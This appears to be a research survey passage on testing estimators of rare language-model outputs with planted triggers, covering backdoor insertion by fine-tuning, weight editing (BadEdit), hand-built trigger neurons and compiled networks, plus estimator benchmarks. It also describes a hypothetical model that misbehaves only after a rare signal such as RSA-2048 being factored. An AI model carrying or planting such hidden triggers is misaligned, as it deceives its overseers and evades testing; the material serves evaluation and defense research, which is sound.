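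The organisers scored entries on how well the submitted strings made the model produce the targets, and on how closely those strings resembled the real triggers. Maloyan and colleagues report that the winning entry scored 0.987 on the first measure and 0.167 on the second. Random sentences of the right general kind would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17 on resemblance through chance overlaps in wording, so the contestants had learned almost nothing about the planted triggers, even though they had become very good at producing the planted outputs.

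Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), whose team won the competition for the smaller model, describe their method in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*. They used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a search method that uses the model's gradients to repeatedly swap tokens in a string and make a chosen output more likely. After tuning, it forced every target output, taking an average of 17 seconds each on one graphics processor. They also started the search from the real triggers to see whether it would move away from them. In the model used for the final test, it stayed at about a third of the triggers. For the rest, small changes to the trigger made the planted output even more likely.

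The organisers had trained the final models to resist such searches, which helped. In an earlier model from the competition's development phase, the search stayed at only 5.5% of the real triggers. Extra training can therefore make a trigger tighter, but many unplanned strings still worked. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests, as a hypothesis rather than a measured trend, that the gap between forcing an output and recovering its real trigger widens as models grow.

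These results show why the planted trigger's probability is a poor guide to the output rate. Suppose D draws ten tokens independently and uniformly, and the trigger is one exact sequence of ten. Every other ten-token sequence is equally probable, so if a million unplanned sequences also produce the output, the output rate is about a million times the calculated one. Even then, a tester who sampled for years might not see any of them. A search that finds one in seconds suggests that there may be many, but it doesn't give the background rate, because a search can find strings that random sampling would practically never produce.

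Numerical precision also caused a problem in the competition. Straznickas and colleagues forced every target on their own machines but scored 97% and 98% on the official leaderboards, because a different batch size (the number of inputs a computer processes together) slightly changed the rounding in 16-bit arithmetic. A string near the boundary could trigger the output in one setting but not the other. For a rare output, the tester should fix the precision and batch size as part of the definition of M, and use the same settings for the reference and the estimator.

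### Editing the weights

A tester can also change the weights directly. Reese and colleagues describe Rank-One Model Editing, which treats one layer of a language model as a store of keys and values. The editor runs examples containing the trigger through the model and records the layer's typical internal activity as the key. The editor then uses optimisation to find a value that would make the model produce the desired output, and applies a formula to change the weights so that the key retrieves that value. BadEdit, a method based on this technique, needed only 15 clean examples and their triggered counterparts. It often achieved firing rates near 100% on models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters.

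Editing is faster than fine-tuning but does not fix the background rate. The simplest edit, with one key, adds a matrix u·vᵀ to the layer's weights. For an input that produces activity x in that layer, the layer's output changes by u multiplied by v·x, which is zero only if x is exactly at right angles to v. The edit therefore changes the layer's output at least slightly for nearly every input, and the tester must again use sampling to learn how often the change is enough to produce "tea".

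What the tester needs is a change that is exactly zero unless the whole trigger is present. A single artificial neuron can provide this. Let m be the number of the last six characters that match c0ffee. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, can compute

h = max(0, m − 5.5).

The value of h is 0.5 if all six characters match and exactly 0 otherwise. The tester then adds K·h to the network's score for "tea", with K large enough for "tea" to outscore every other token when h is 0.5. The firing rate is now 1, and the network's output is unchanged on every string without the trigger.

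The threshold of 5.5 allows for small errors in the count. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, information moves between positions through attention. Attention takes weighted averages, so the count might arrive as 4.98 or 5.03 instead of 5. As long as the error is smaller than half a character, h is still exactly zero for near-misses. This requires the unit to be a true ReLU, because the smoother functions in many language models return small nonzero values for negative inputs. The count must also be stored in a separate part of the network, so that other calculations don't interfere with it.

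The output rate can still differ from the calculation because the original network may already output "tea" on one string in a hundred million, and the neuron doesn't prevent that.

### Reserving an output

The tester can close this gap by choosing an output that the original network can never give. For example, the tester can add a new token to the network's vocabulary and set its score to the average of all the other tokens' scores, minus 1. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so the new token can never have the top score on its own, on any input, tested or not. Setting the score takes no new machinery, because a language model's last step already multiplies its internal activity by a list of weights for each token. The tester gives the new token the average of the other tokens' lists.

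With the neuron attached, the new token's score becomes

score("tea") = average of the other scores − 1 + K·h.

When h is zero, "tea" always loses, so the background rate is exactly zero and the tester doesn't need the many runs it would take to measure it. When the trigger is present, "tea" wins if K/2 is greater than 1 plus the largest possible gap between the top score and the average. Many networks rescale their internal activity to a limited size just before the last step, which lets the tester calculate a large enough K from the weights. Without such a limit, the tester can pick a large K and measure the firing rate with relatively few runs on strings that end in c0ffee.

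This construction works for a network of any size and a trigger of any rarity, but it relies on the network choosing its top-scoring token. If the network samples its output, every token with a finite score has some chance of appearing, so the tester has to set the score for "tea" to minus infinity whenever h is zero.

Reserving a token helps much less when the tester plants the trigger by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the new token's weights along with all the others, so its score is no longer the average of the other tokens' scores. The tester then no longer knows the token's background rate, which was zero before fine-tuning.

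The drawback of the exact method is that the planted part is conspicuous. In the extreme case, it is an if-statement attached to a network, and an estimator that inspects the weights might find it for that reason alone. Reese and colleagues excluded backdoors in a network's architecture from their programme because a buyer could find them fairly easily by inspection. They also found fine-tuned backdoors easier to detect than ones trained from scratch, so the planting method can affect detectors' scores too.

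### Compiling a program into a network

The tester can also build the whole network from a program instead of adding a trigger to an existing network. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns human-readable code into the weights of a transformer, to give researchers who study the insides of networks test cases they fully understand. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) explains that the compiler turns rules for pairing positions into attention weights, and functions with a finite set of inputs into lookup tables. It can only approximate continuous functions, to whatever accuracy the user requests.

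A trigger like "ends in c0ffee" needs only the exact parts. A program can check whether each of the last six characters matches, then look up the six results in a table with 2^6 = 64 rows. Only one row gives "tea", so the firing rate is 1 and the background rate is 0. A trigger that depends on a continuous quantity, such as whether the fraction of vowels exceeds some threshold, would need more care, because a small approximation error could put borderline inputs on the wrong side of the threshold.

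*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that compiled networks contain only the components their program needs, and that their attention is "hard", meaning that it selects positions outright instead of spreading weight over many. Tracr's developers expect that nobody will compile a full language model with it. An estimator tested on a compiled network doesn't have to handle the extra components found in a trained one.

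The same 2026 paper also describes a collection of 86 programs, with transformers trained to reproduce each program's internal steps so that their weights look more like those of ordinary networks. But a network trained to imitate an exact program may match it on every test input and still differ from it on one input in a billion, so the rate calculated from the program may not be the network's actual output rate.

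### Which answers are known by construction

| How the tester plants the trigger | Firing rate | Background rate | What this establishes about the output rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Cheap to measure (81–100% in the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested on a fixed sentence) | Unknown below the reach of sampling | A lower bound |
| Rank-one weight edit | Cheap to measure, often near 100% | Unknown below the reach of sampling | A lower bound |
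| Hand-written neuron, existing output | 1 | Same as in the original network | Exact only if the original rate is known |
| Hand-written neuron, reserved output | 1 | 0 | Exact |
| Compiled program with a finite lookup table | 1 | 0 | Exact |

Only the methods in the last two rows give an output rate that is known by construction. Each comes with a short proof that covers every possible input, so the output rate equals the trigger probability. The tester should still run a few thousand triggered strings and near-misses, because a coding error, such as checking the wrong six positions, would mean the proof doesn't apply to the network that was built. If the input space is small enough to run in full, any of the five methods will do, because the tester can count how often the output occurs.

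With a fine-tuned trigger, the trigger probability is known by construction, but the output rate isn't. The trigger is still a sound test if it is common enough for the output rate to be measured. At a trigger probability of 10^-7, 2^32 random inputs should produce about 430 hits, enough to measure the output rate, including stray outputs, to within about 5%. At 10^-12, where a calculated answer would be most useful, a tester can fail an estimator for going too low but not for going too high, because stray outputs could raise the true rate above the trigger probability.

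## How does each type of estimator behave on a planted trigger?

An estimator's result depends on how the network computes the output from the trigger, as well as on how rare the trigger is. The examples here use three idealised networks that output "tea" on exactly the strings that end in "c0ffee". Each network therefore has an output rate of 16^-6, or 5.96 × 10^-8, and every estimator gets 65,536 runs. The formulas come from the estimators' developers, but the results for these networks are calculated by hand, not measured.

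The margin is the score for "tea" minus the highest other score. The network outputs "tea" when the margin is positive. As before, m is how many of the last six characters match c0ffee.

In the counting network, the margin is m − 5.5, so the trigger is graded: each correct character moves the network closer to outputting "tea". The switch network uses the hand-written neuron and reserved output described earlier. Its trigger is all-or-nothing because the margin never rises above −1 until all six characters match. The two-halves network has an internal value L that is 1 if the first three characters are c0f and 0 otherwise, and a value R that is 1 if the last three are fee and 0 otherwise. Its margin is L + R − 1.5.

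### Searching for inputs

In importance sampling, if p(x) is the probability of input x under D and q(x) is its probability under the distribution that replaces D, then

output rate = average of [p(x)/q(x)] · C(M(x)), with x drawn from q.

This estimate is right on average for any q that can produce every triggering input. A good q makes it less noisy. The method needs the exact value of p(x), which is easy to compute when the characters are independent.

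Wu and Hilton tested two importance samplers. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) keeps the tokens independent but changes their probabilities at each position i:

q_i(v) ∝ p_i(v) · exp(s_i(v)/T).

Here s_i(v) measures how much token v at position i tends to raise the target's score, and T is a temperature that controls how strongly s changes the distribution. The method computes s_i(v) by drawing inputs from q and averaging the gradient of the target's score with respect to the choice of token. Since s and q depend on each other, the method starts from the ordinary distribution and updates both after each batch.

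In the counting network, the gradient is 1 for the correct character at each of the last six positions and 0 for everything else. If exp(1/T) = 15, each correct character has probability 1/2 instead of 1/16, and a string ends in c0ffee with probability 1/64. Once q has settled, 65,536 samples contain about 1,024 hits, each weighted by (1/8)^6. The estimate averages 16^-6 with an error of about 3%. A lower temperature would reduce the error further but concentrate the samples on c0ffee, so ITGIS could miss any unplanned ending that produces "tea".

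In the switch network, the neuron's gradient is exactly zero unless all six characters match. With no gradient to guide its sampling, ITGIS draws from the ordinary distribution and returns zero about 255 times in 256.

The gradient can be misleading if the planted neuron uses GELU, a smooth alternative to the ReLU. Parulekar and Liu note that the models in this benchmark use GELU. If the neuron applies it to m − 5.5, the output is −0.02 for three matches, −0.10 for four, −0.15 for five and +0.35 for six. The score for "tea" therefore falls as a string gets closer to the trigger, until the last character completes it. With four or fewer matches, the gradient points away from c0ffee.

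Wu and Hilton's other importance sampler, Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS), takes a random walk through whole inputs. It aims for the distribution

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(S(x)/T),

where S(x) is the target's score on x. At each step, the method picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a new token there, and calculates an acceptance probability. If φ(x'|x) is the probability of proposing x' from x, it accepts the move with probability

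min(1, [q(x') · φ(x|x')] / [q(x) · φ(x'|x)]).

Otherwise it stays where it is. Under this rule, the walk visits inputs in proportion to q in the long run. The output rate is Z times the walk's average of exp(−S(x)/T) · C(M(x)), where Z is the average of exp(S(x)/T) over D.

For the counting network at the same temperature, with the score measured from zero matches, exp(S/T) is 15^m for a string with m matches. Then Z is 43.5, one step in 64 is a hit, and the formula gives 43.5/(64 × 15^6), which is again 16^-6. But the estimator also needs a value for Z, and estimating it from 65,536 ordinary inputs would give an error of about 30%, because strings with many matches are rare and have very large values of 15^m.

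MHIS can handle some triggers that ITGIS can't. Suppose the trigger is that the last six characters repeat the six before them, which also has probability 16^-6, and the score rises with each repeated character. No character is better than any other on average, so ITGIS's scores start out equal and don't guide sampling toward the trigger. MHIS works with one string at a time, and the gradient at any particular string shows which replacement would create another match.

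On the switch network, MHIS also has no gradient to follow. The distribution q may put most of its probability on strings that end in c0ffee, but the walk has to find one by chance first. Because each step changes only one character, 65,536 steps try fewer different endings than 65,536 fresh samples would.

The two-halves network is easier to search because about 16 in 65,536 ordinary inputs complete c0f, and another 16 complete fee. Those inputs give ITGIS a weak gradient, which a low enough temperature can amplify. MHIS needs two searches with odds of one in 4,096, instead of one search with odds of one in 16.8 million. Whether either method succeeds within the budget depends on the temperature and on chance.

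### Extrapolating from ordinary inputs

Activation extrapolation doesn't require finding a triggering input. The simplest version is Wu and Hilton's Gaussian baseline, which runs the network on n ordinary inputs, records the margin on each, and fits a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ to the margins. The estimate is the probability that a draw from this distribution exceeds zero, Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

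In the counting network, the margin has a mean of −5.125 and a standard deviation of 0.593. Zero is therefore 8.64 standard deviations above the mean, and the normal estimate is about 3 × 10^-18. This is about 20 billion times too low because the number of matches has a much heavier upper tail than a normal distribution with the same mean and variance.

In the switch network, the ordinary margins contain no information about the trigger, but the baseline still returns a positive number. If the margin averages −8 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the estimate is 4.8 × 10^-8, which is only 19% below the true probability. The match is a coincidence, because a sixteen-character trigger would produce the same estimate even though its probability is 5 × 10^-20. A tester can detect such coincidences by varying the trigger's length, since a correct estimate falls by a factor of 16 for each extra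 character.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the activations just before the network computes its final scores. It works as follows:

1. Run n ordinary inputs and record the activations.
2. Whiten them, meaning shift and rescale them so that every direction has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated.
3. Choose a direction d, and split each whitened activation u into a part a along d and a remainder b.
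4. Combine every a with every b, and count the share of the n² combinations that would produce the target.

If the final scores are linear in the activations, the values of a that work with a given b form a single interval. The program can therefore sort the values of a and count those in each interval instead of testing all 65,536² (about 4.3 billion) combinations.

The two-halves network shows why this can work. Suppose d points along L, so that a carries L and b carries R. About 16 inputs have L = 1 and about 16 have R = 1. Pairing every a with every b therefore gives about 16 × 16 = 256 successes out of 2^32, which matches the true probability of 16^-6. The two counts vary by chance, so a single run has an error of about 35%, but QLD gets a good estimate even when none of the sampled inputs ends in c0ffee.

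This depends on a direction that separates the halves, which QLD's published rule doesn't give. The rule finds the shortest whitened activation that would produce the target and uses its direction. Since L and R are equally rare and equally important, that direction lies midway between them. Then a carries the sum L + R, and b has no effect on the margin. In all but about one run in 256, no ordinary input has both halves, so QLD returns zero.

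The rule can also fail in the other direction. Suppose "tea" beats one rival token only if L exceeds a threshold c, and beats another only if R exceeds c. Any c between 0 and 1 gives the same outputs on real inputs, where L and R are always 0 or 1, but the choice of c can change QLD's estimate. The published direction is still midway. Combining the a of an input that has one half with the b of an input that has neither gives an artificial activation with L = R = 1/2. If c is 0.6, QLD rejects these combinations and returns zero, but if c is 0.4, it accepts them and returns about 1 in 2,048, which is 8,192 times too high.

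Even the best direction helps only if the cause of the output splits usefully between the two parts. Wu and Hilton's appendix covers causes that lie wholly in one part, split evenly, or split unevenly. With an even split, n inputs can reveal probabilities down to about 1/n², or 2 × 10^-10 for 65,536 inputs. If c0ffee splits into two characters and four, the longer piece appears only once on average among those inputs, and there is a 37% chance it doesn't appear at all. In the counting network, the whole count lies along a single direction. Ordinary inputs rarely have more than four matches, and no choice of b can raise the count to six.

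### Climbing in steps

Adaptive multilevel splitting replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones. It starts with a population of samples, keeps those with the highest scores, and copies them to replace the rest. It then moves the copies at random without letting their scores fall below the current level. The estimate is the product of the shares of samples that survived each level.

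In the counting network, a version that worked on inputs could use the number of matches as its levels. About 32% of strings have at least one match. Of those, 15% have at least two, and the shares that reach each of the next four levels are 8.5%, 4.9%, 2.6% and 1.1%. The product of all six shares is 16^-6, but even the hardest step has a probability of 1 in 91. The switch network lacks the first five levels, because a string with five matches scores no higher than one with none.

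Text is awkward to move around in small steps, so Parulekar and Liu's version, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), works on activations. It records the activations from 65,536 ordinary inputs and whitens them. It then treats the coordinates as independent draws from a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal. Call the fitted density π. The score is the margin, and each level is set so that about 40% of the population of 2,000 survives. To move an activation u, the method proposes

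u' = u + h · ∇log π(u) + √(2h) · ξ,

where h is a step size and ξ is random normal noise. It rejects any move that falls below the current level, and uses the Metropolis–Hastings rule on the rest. The gradient in this formula pulls activations back towards typical values. The rising levels are what push them towards the target.

An estimate of 6 × 10^-8 would take 18 levels at 40% and a last one at 87%. With 900 proposed moves per activation at each level, that comes to about 34 million evaluations of the final layer. These take much less compute than full runs of the network, but a budget that counts only network runs leaves them out.

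GA-AMLS estimates how often its fitted distribution produces the target, which may differ greatly from how often the inputs do. If one whitened coordinate in the counting network contains only the count, the estimate is the chance that a Student-t variable exceeds 8.64, about 1.7 × 10^-4, which is nearly 3,000 times too high. But the tester can choose any rotation of the whitened coordinates. For the same network and trigger, a rotation that spread the count evenly over 512 coordinates, the number in Parulekar and Liu's models, would give an estimate of about 2.5 × 10^-8, less than half the right answer.

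For the two-halves network, giving L and R one coordinate each produces an estimate of about 2 × 10^-9, which is 26 times too low. Nearly all of this estimate comes from activations that no input can produce, where L or R alone reaches 1.5. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that the extreme activations their sampler finds may not correspond to any sequence of tokens.

In the switch network, the planted neuron was zero on every recorded input, so the fitted distribution keeps it at zero and the reserved output can never have the top score. The population's scores stop rising, and a tester who ends the run there reports zero. If the output were an ordinary token, other activations might raise its score to the top, and GA-AMLS would then return the same positive number whether the trigger had six characters or sixteen.

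### Calculating from the weights

Cumulant propagation calculates the cumulants of each layer from those of the layer before, without running samples through the network. Cumulants are summary statistics of a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. The higher-order ones describe departures from a normal distribution, for which they are all zero. Wu and colleagues calculate cumulants up to a maximum order K, which they set between 1 and 4 in their experiments.

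A layer that multiplies by a weight matrix is straightforward, because each k-th-order cumulant changes by a known formula with k copies of the matrix. An activation function such as the ReLU is harder. The method writes it as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a family suited to normal distributions, and drops the terms beyond a certain order. For two normal inputs Z_i and Z_j, for example, the covariance after an activation function g is

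Cov[g(Z_i), g(Z_j)] = Σ (1/k!) · c_k(i) · c_k(j) · Cov[Z_i, Z_j]^k, summing over k from 1 upwards,

where c_k(i) and c_k(j) are the Hermite coefficients of g for the two inputs. Dropping terms works well when the covariance is small, as it usually is between different neurons in a wide random network. It works badly for a neuron's covariance with itself, so Wu and colleagues calculate those cases separately. Without this correction, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider. At the end, the method reads off the mean of the output. If the last step is a threshold that gives 1 or 0, this mean is a probability.

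Their networks take normally distributed numbers as input, but the cumulants of random characters are just as easy to write down. For c0ffee, m has a mean of 0.375 and a variance of 0.352. With K = 2, the calculation treats m as normal and gives 3 × 10^-18 for the chance that it exceeds 5.5, the same as the Gaussian baseline. With K = 3, it adds a correction for skewness:

Pr[m > 5.5] ≈ 1 − Φ(z) + (κ₃/6σ³) · (z² − 1) · ϕ(z).

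Here z is 8.64, σ is the standard deviation of m, κ₃ is its third cumulant, and ϕ is the standard normal density. The estimate rises to about 4 × 10^-16, which is still over 100 million times too low.

These figures apply to both the counting network and the switch network. The flat gradient makes no difference, because the method takes the count and the threshold from the weights. The method has trouble because the exact probability depends on sixth-order moments. That probability is the average of m(m−1)(m−2)(m−3)(m−4)(m−5), divided by 720, since this product is 720 when m is 6 and zero otherwise.

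A planted trigger is also outside the method's guarantees, which cover networks with random weights. Wu and colleagues list learned and adversarially chosen networks as open problems. *Competing with sampling* (Alignment Research Center, 2025) gives one reason, using a two-layer network whose second layer may have any weights. The largest cumulants in such a network need not be the low-order ones, so dropping the high orders may discard most of the answer, as it does for a hand-written neuron that fires only when six matches occur at once.

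### The wiring decides the winner

| Estimator | Counting network | Switch network | Two-halves network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 6 × 10^-8 | Usually 0 | Depends on temperature and luck |
| MHIS | 6 × 10^-8 | Usually 0 | Depends on temperature and luck |
| Gaussian baseline | 3 × 10^-18 | Unrelated to the trigger | About 10^-1002 |
| QLD, published direction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QLD, direction that separates the halves | Not possible | Not possible | 6 × 10^-8 |
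| GA-AMLS | 1.7 × 10^-4 or 2.5 × 10^-8, depending on rotation | 0 | 2 × 10^-9 |
| Cumulant propagation, K = 2 | 3 × 10^-18 | 3 × 10^-18 | Effectively 0 |

The true probability is 6 × 10^-8 in every column. A designer can favor importance sampling by planting the counting network, or favor QLD by planting two halves and supplying a suitable direction. On the switch network, no method comes close except by accident. A claim that an estimator can detect planted triggers of probability 10^-8 is therefore incomplete unless it also says how the network is wired.

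Real networks don't fit these three cases neatly, and fine-tuning doesn't let the tester choose the wiring. But the tester can measure how graded a trigger is by generating strings with zero to six matching characters and recording the average margin for each number of matches. This takes a few thousand runs. Bullwinkel and colleagues did something similar when they tested subsets of their trigger's tokens. A steady rise in the margin suggests that gradients will help, while a flat line with a jump at the end suggests that they won't. Finding halves takes a little more work because the tester must check which characters match as well as how many.

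### Independent parts and independence assumptions

QLD's success on the two-halves network is partly circular, because the test makes QLD's main assumption true by construction. QLD assumes that its two parts are independent and multiplies the frequencies it finds in the sample. The tester also finds the right answer by multiplying 16^-3 by 16^-3, which is correct because D draws the characters independently.

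The Alignment Research Center uses a similar structure to show why understanding a network might beat sampling. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, and the conditions are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10^-18. Sampling would need about 10^18 runs to see one, but measuring the three conditions separately takes about 3 million. (That is enough for only a rough figure. An error of 10% would take about 300 million runs, if each run checks all three conditions.)

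In the Alignment Research Center's example, the estimator has to analyze the network and the input distribution well enough to establish that the conditions are independent. A test with independent parts can't show whether it has done this, because an estimator that worked out the independence from the weights gets the same score as one that assumes everything is independent.

Several of the methods assume some form of independence. Parulekar and Liu say that QLD tends to overestimate rare outputs because whitening removes correlations but doesn't make the parts independent. They also say that GA-AMLS has a similar weakness, since its fitted distribution treats the whitened coordinates as independent. Cumulant propagation makes a weaker assumption, but it ignores any dependence that appears only in the cumulant orders it drops.

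A fairer test would use parts that depend on each other in a way the tester can still calculate. For example, the last six characters make up 24 bits, which the tester can divide into eight groups of three. In each group, the first two bits under D are independent fair coin flips, and the third is set so that the number of mismatches with c0ffee is even. Each bit is still fair, and any two bits are still independent. But a group now matches completely with probability 1/4 instead of 1/8, so the trigger probability is 4^-8, or 1 in 65,536. That is 256 times the estimate from multiplying the probabilities of the 24 bits.

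If D makes the number of mismatches odd instead, the trigger never occurs. The bits have the same means and covariances in both versions and when all 24 are independent, so an estimator that uses only those statistics returns the same estimate whether the true probability is 1.5 × 10^-5, 6 × 10^-8 or zero.

### Networks that compute the same thing twice

Dependence can also come from the network itself. The Alignment Research Center gives a counterexample, which it credits to Thomas Read, to any method that models a network one layer at a time. Let h be a complicated function that gives 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, with no pattern that the estimator can find. The network has two steps:

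- The first takes x and passes on the pair (x, h(x)).
- The second takes a pair (x, y), computes h(x) again, and outputs 1 if it equals y.

y and h(x) are always equal, so the network always outputs 1. But a layer-by-layer method can't represent how h(x) depends on x. After the first step, it models y as a coin flip independent of x. At the second step, it models h(x) as another coin flip, so it estimates that the two are equal half the time.

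An error of a factor of two would hardly matter for rare outputs, but the error doubles with each added comparison. If the network computes 24 such functions twice and outputs "tea" when all 24 pairs agree, the method estimates a probability of 2^-24, although the network outputs "tea" every time. That estimate equals the probability of c0ffee, 16^-6. If the network instead outputs "tea" only when some pair disagrees, the method estimates a probability of almost 1, although the true probability is zero.

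The center hopes to solve this with an estimator that detects that both steps perform the same computation and models h(x) as a single coin flip. The estimator would have to model all the layers together instead of discarding information about how each value arose. The center also points out that this approach could fail if a network checks whether its own activations are consistent with each other. These checks always pass on real inputs, but an estimator that gives some probability to inconsistent activations will predict that the checks sometimes fail, and its estimate could then be wrong by any amount.

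Allowing only consistent activations isn't a good solution either. Each consistent set comes from some actual input, so the estimator could give a positive probability only if it had, in effect, found an input that produces the output. The center suggests keeping summary statistics, such as moments, that need not belong to any possible distribution. Cumulant propagation already works roughly this way.

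### Many signs of one cause

A more practical objection is that networks often combine several pieces of evidence for the same fact. For example, a model might misbehave only once someone has factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit challenge number from cryptography, and use ten different checks to guard against false evidence. If the number has been factored, all ten checks pass together. If this happens on one input in a million and the checks fail on the rest, the model misbehaves with probability 10^-6. An estimator that treats the checks as independent gives 10^-60, and each extra check makes its estimate too low by a further factor of a million.

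Ignoring dependence can also make an estimate too high. A model might write fake instructions for a biological weapon in a science-fiction story but never give real ones. An estimator that ignores the connection between the fictional setting and the fake content could predict real instructions. To avoid both errors, an estimator seems to need much of the model's own understanding of its inputs.

ARC replies that an estimator doesn't have to find every dependence from scratch, because training has already selected the ones that matter, which shows that an efficient procedure can find them. *Competing with sampling* proposes building an explanation of the network alongside its training, using a similar amount of compute. The explanation would include, for example, the fact that different parts of the network reuse the same inputs. In a discussion of the earlier proposal, one of its authors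 accepted much of the objection and thought it fairly unlikely that the whole plan would work as hoped.

A tester can plant a shared cause as easily as independent parts. For example, four neurons could each detect the full c0ffee, with the network outputting "tea" only when all four are active. The output rate is still 16^-6, but multiplying the four neurons' probabilities gives 16^-24, or about 10^-29. The neurons almost certainly won't be active in any of 65,536 ordinary runs, so the sample won't show that they always activate together. An estimator has to get this information from the weights or from an explanation.

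An explanation might simply give the estimator the answer. The center noticed this problem in its own proposal, where an explanation could just state the output rate. Its solution is to fix the explanation first and then ask about many randomly chosen cases. A planted-trigger test could do this by first explaining how the four neurons work, then choosing the trigger's length and spelling at random.

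## How well do estimators do where the answer has been measured or computed?

A brief search found no published tests of probability estimators on planted triggers. The available evidence comes from rare outputs that nobody planted, in networks where researchers could get a reference probability another way, usually by running the network billions of times. Several estimators beat ordinary sampling in these tests, but which one did best differs between tests, largely because the tests score errors differently.

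### The standard benchmark

Wu and Hilton tested their estimators on three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and computer code. They used eight input distributions with independently drawn tokens, such as hexadecimal characters, English words or Spanish words. For each model and distribution, they randomly picked 256 target tokens from those whose measured rates, over 2^32 inputs, were between 10^-9 and 10^-5. There were about 6,000 targets in total, and each estimator had 2^16 model calls per target. Wu and Hilton developed the methods on four of the distributions and kept the other four for the final test, to avoid tuning the methods to it.

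### Scoring a wrong answer

The true rates in this benchmark span four orders of magnitude. With ordinary squared error, the commonest tokens would decide the result, since being wrong by a factor of ten at 10^-5 costs a hundred million times as much as at 10^-9. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss instead. If r is the true rate divided by the estimate,

loss = r − ln r − 1.

The loss is zero when the estimate is right. It depends only on the ratio between the estimate and the true probability, so the same proportional error gives the same loss however rare the output is. Underestimates give much larger losses than overestimates. The loss is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. For errors of a factor of a thousand, the losses are 5.9 and 992.

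The Itakura–Saito loss is also a proper scoring rule, which means that an estimator minimizes its expected loss by reporting the probability-weighted average of the possible values. If the evidence leaves a rate equally likely to be 10^-5 or 10^-9, the best report is their average, about 5 × 10^-6. Under squared error on a log scale, a common alternative, the best report would be 10^-7, which is fifty times too low for predicting the number of incidents.

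The drawback is that an estimate of zero makes r infinite, and importance samplers return zero whenever they fail to find a triggering input. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by transforming each estimate x into

a·x^c + b

before scoring it. Here b replaces the zeros, while a and c shift and stretch the other estimates. Wu and Hilton chose the three numbers to minimise the loss against the reference probabilities, separately for each method and distribution. When scoring a token, they used values fitted to the other tokens, so that no token's answer influenced its own correction.

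The fit helps methods that return zeros, but it also hides consistent errors. If a method's estimates were all 1,000 times too low, it would still get a perfect score, because a = 1,000 corrects them. The score therefore measures how well an estimator distinguishes rarer tokens from more common ones, more than how accurate its estimates are. Parulekar and Liu object that someone assessing a real model would have no known answers to fit to. The fit is also useless with a single planted trigger, because its three adjustable numbers can match one known answer exactly.

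A method that ignores the network can still get a respectable score. If the true rates are spread evenly on a log scale between 10^-9 and 10^-5, always answering 1.1 × 10^-6 gives an average loss of about 2.4. Wu and Hilton included the best constant estimate as a baseline for this reason.

After the fit, the importance samplers did best on average over the eight distributions, followed by QLD, the Gaussian baseline and the best constant. ITGIS was the better importance sampler on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton suspect that larger models respond more to combinations of tokens, which ITGIS can't represent.

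### The ranking without the fit

Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison on the same models, distributions and references, but scored the raw estimates. They also added their own method, GA-AMLS. To keep the loss finite at zero, they introduced the shifted-power loss. For a true rate p and an estimate e, it is

loss = p^(α−2−γ) × ∫ (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt, integrating from t = p to t = e.

The small number ε keeps the loss finite when e is zero. The parameter α controls how much more heavily the loss penalizes an underestimate than an overestimate. At α = 1.5 it penalizes the two about equally, and at α = 2 with ε = 0 it equals the Itakura–Saito loss. The parameter γ gives extra weight to the rarest targets and is zero in the main comparisons.

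| Estimate | Itakura–Saito loss | Shifted-power loss, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 10 times too low | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 times too high | 5.9 | 59 |
| 1,000 times too low | 992 | 59 |
| Zero | Infinite | 30 to 3,400, depending on the true rate |

(The first four figures in the last column leave out ε. Including it makes little difference except to large underestimates of the rarest targets. At a true rate of 10^-9, it lowers the cost of an estimate 1,000 times too low from 59 to about 26. The figures for zero use the value that Parulekar and Liu chose, 3.5 × 10^-12.)

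Their average losses over the eight distributions were:

| Model | Penalty | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | α = 1.5 | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 layers | α = 1.5 | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 layers | α = 1.5 | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 layer | α = 2 | 312,000 | 83,800 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 layers | α = 2 | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | α = 2 | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

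The importance samplers, which did best in Wu and Hilton's comparison, come last in every row. The main reason seems to be their estimates of zero, which Wu and Hilton's fit had replaced with sensible values. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the public code for QLD that wrongly rejected some solutions when searching for the shortest activation that gives the target. The fix improved QLD's results, so it may partly explain why QLD now outperforms the importance samplers.

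A zero may not deserve such a large penalty, because anyone using an importance sampler knows it means the search found nothing and could report a small positive number instead. Choosing ε amounts to making a similar decision for the user. When Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude, the importance samplers' losses fell steeply as ε grew, but GA-AMLS kept the lowest loss at α = 1.5 in the one-layer and four-layer models across that range.

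One of Wu and Hilton's findings, that the better method depends on model size, still holds when the scoring changes. At α = 1.5, ITGIS beat MHIS on six of the eight distributions in both the one-layer and two-layer models, while MHIS beat ITGIS on six of the eight in the four-layer model. The better method also depends on the distribution, since MHIS did better on hexadecimal strings in all three models and ITGIS did better on Spanish in all three.

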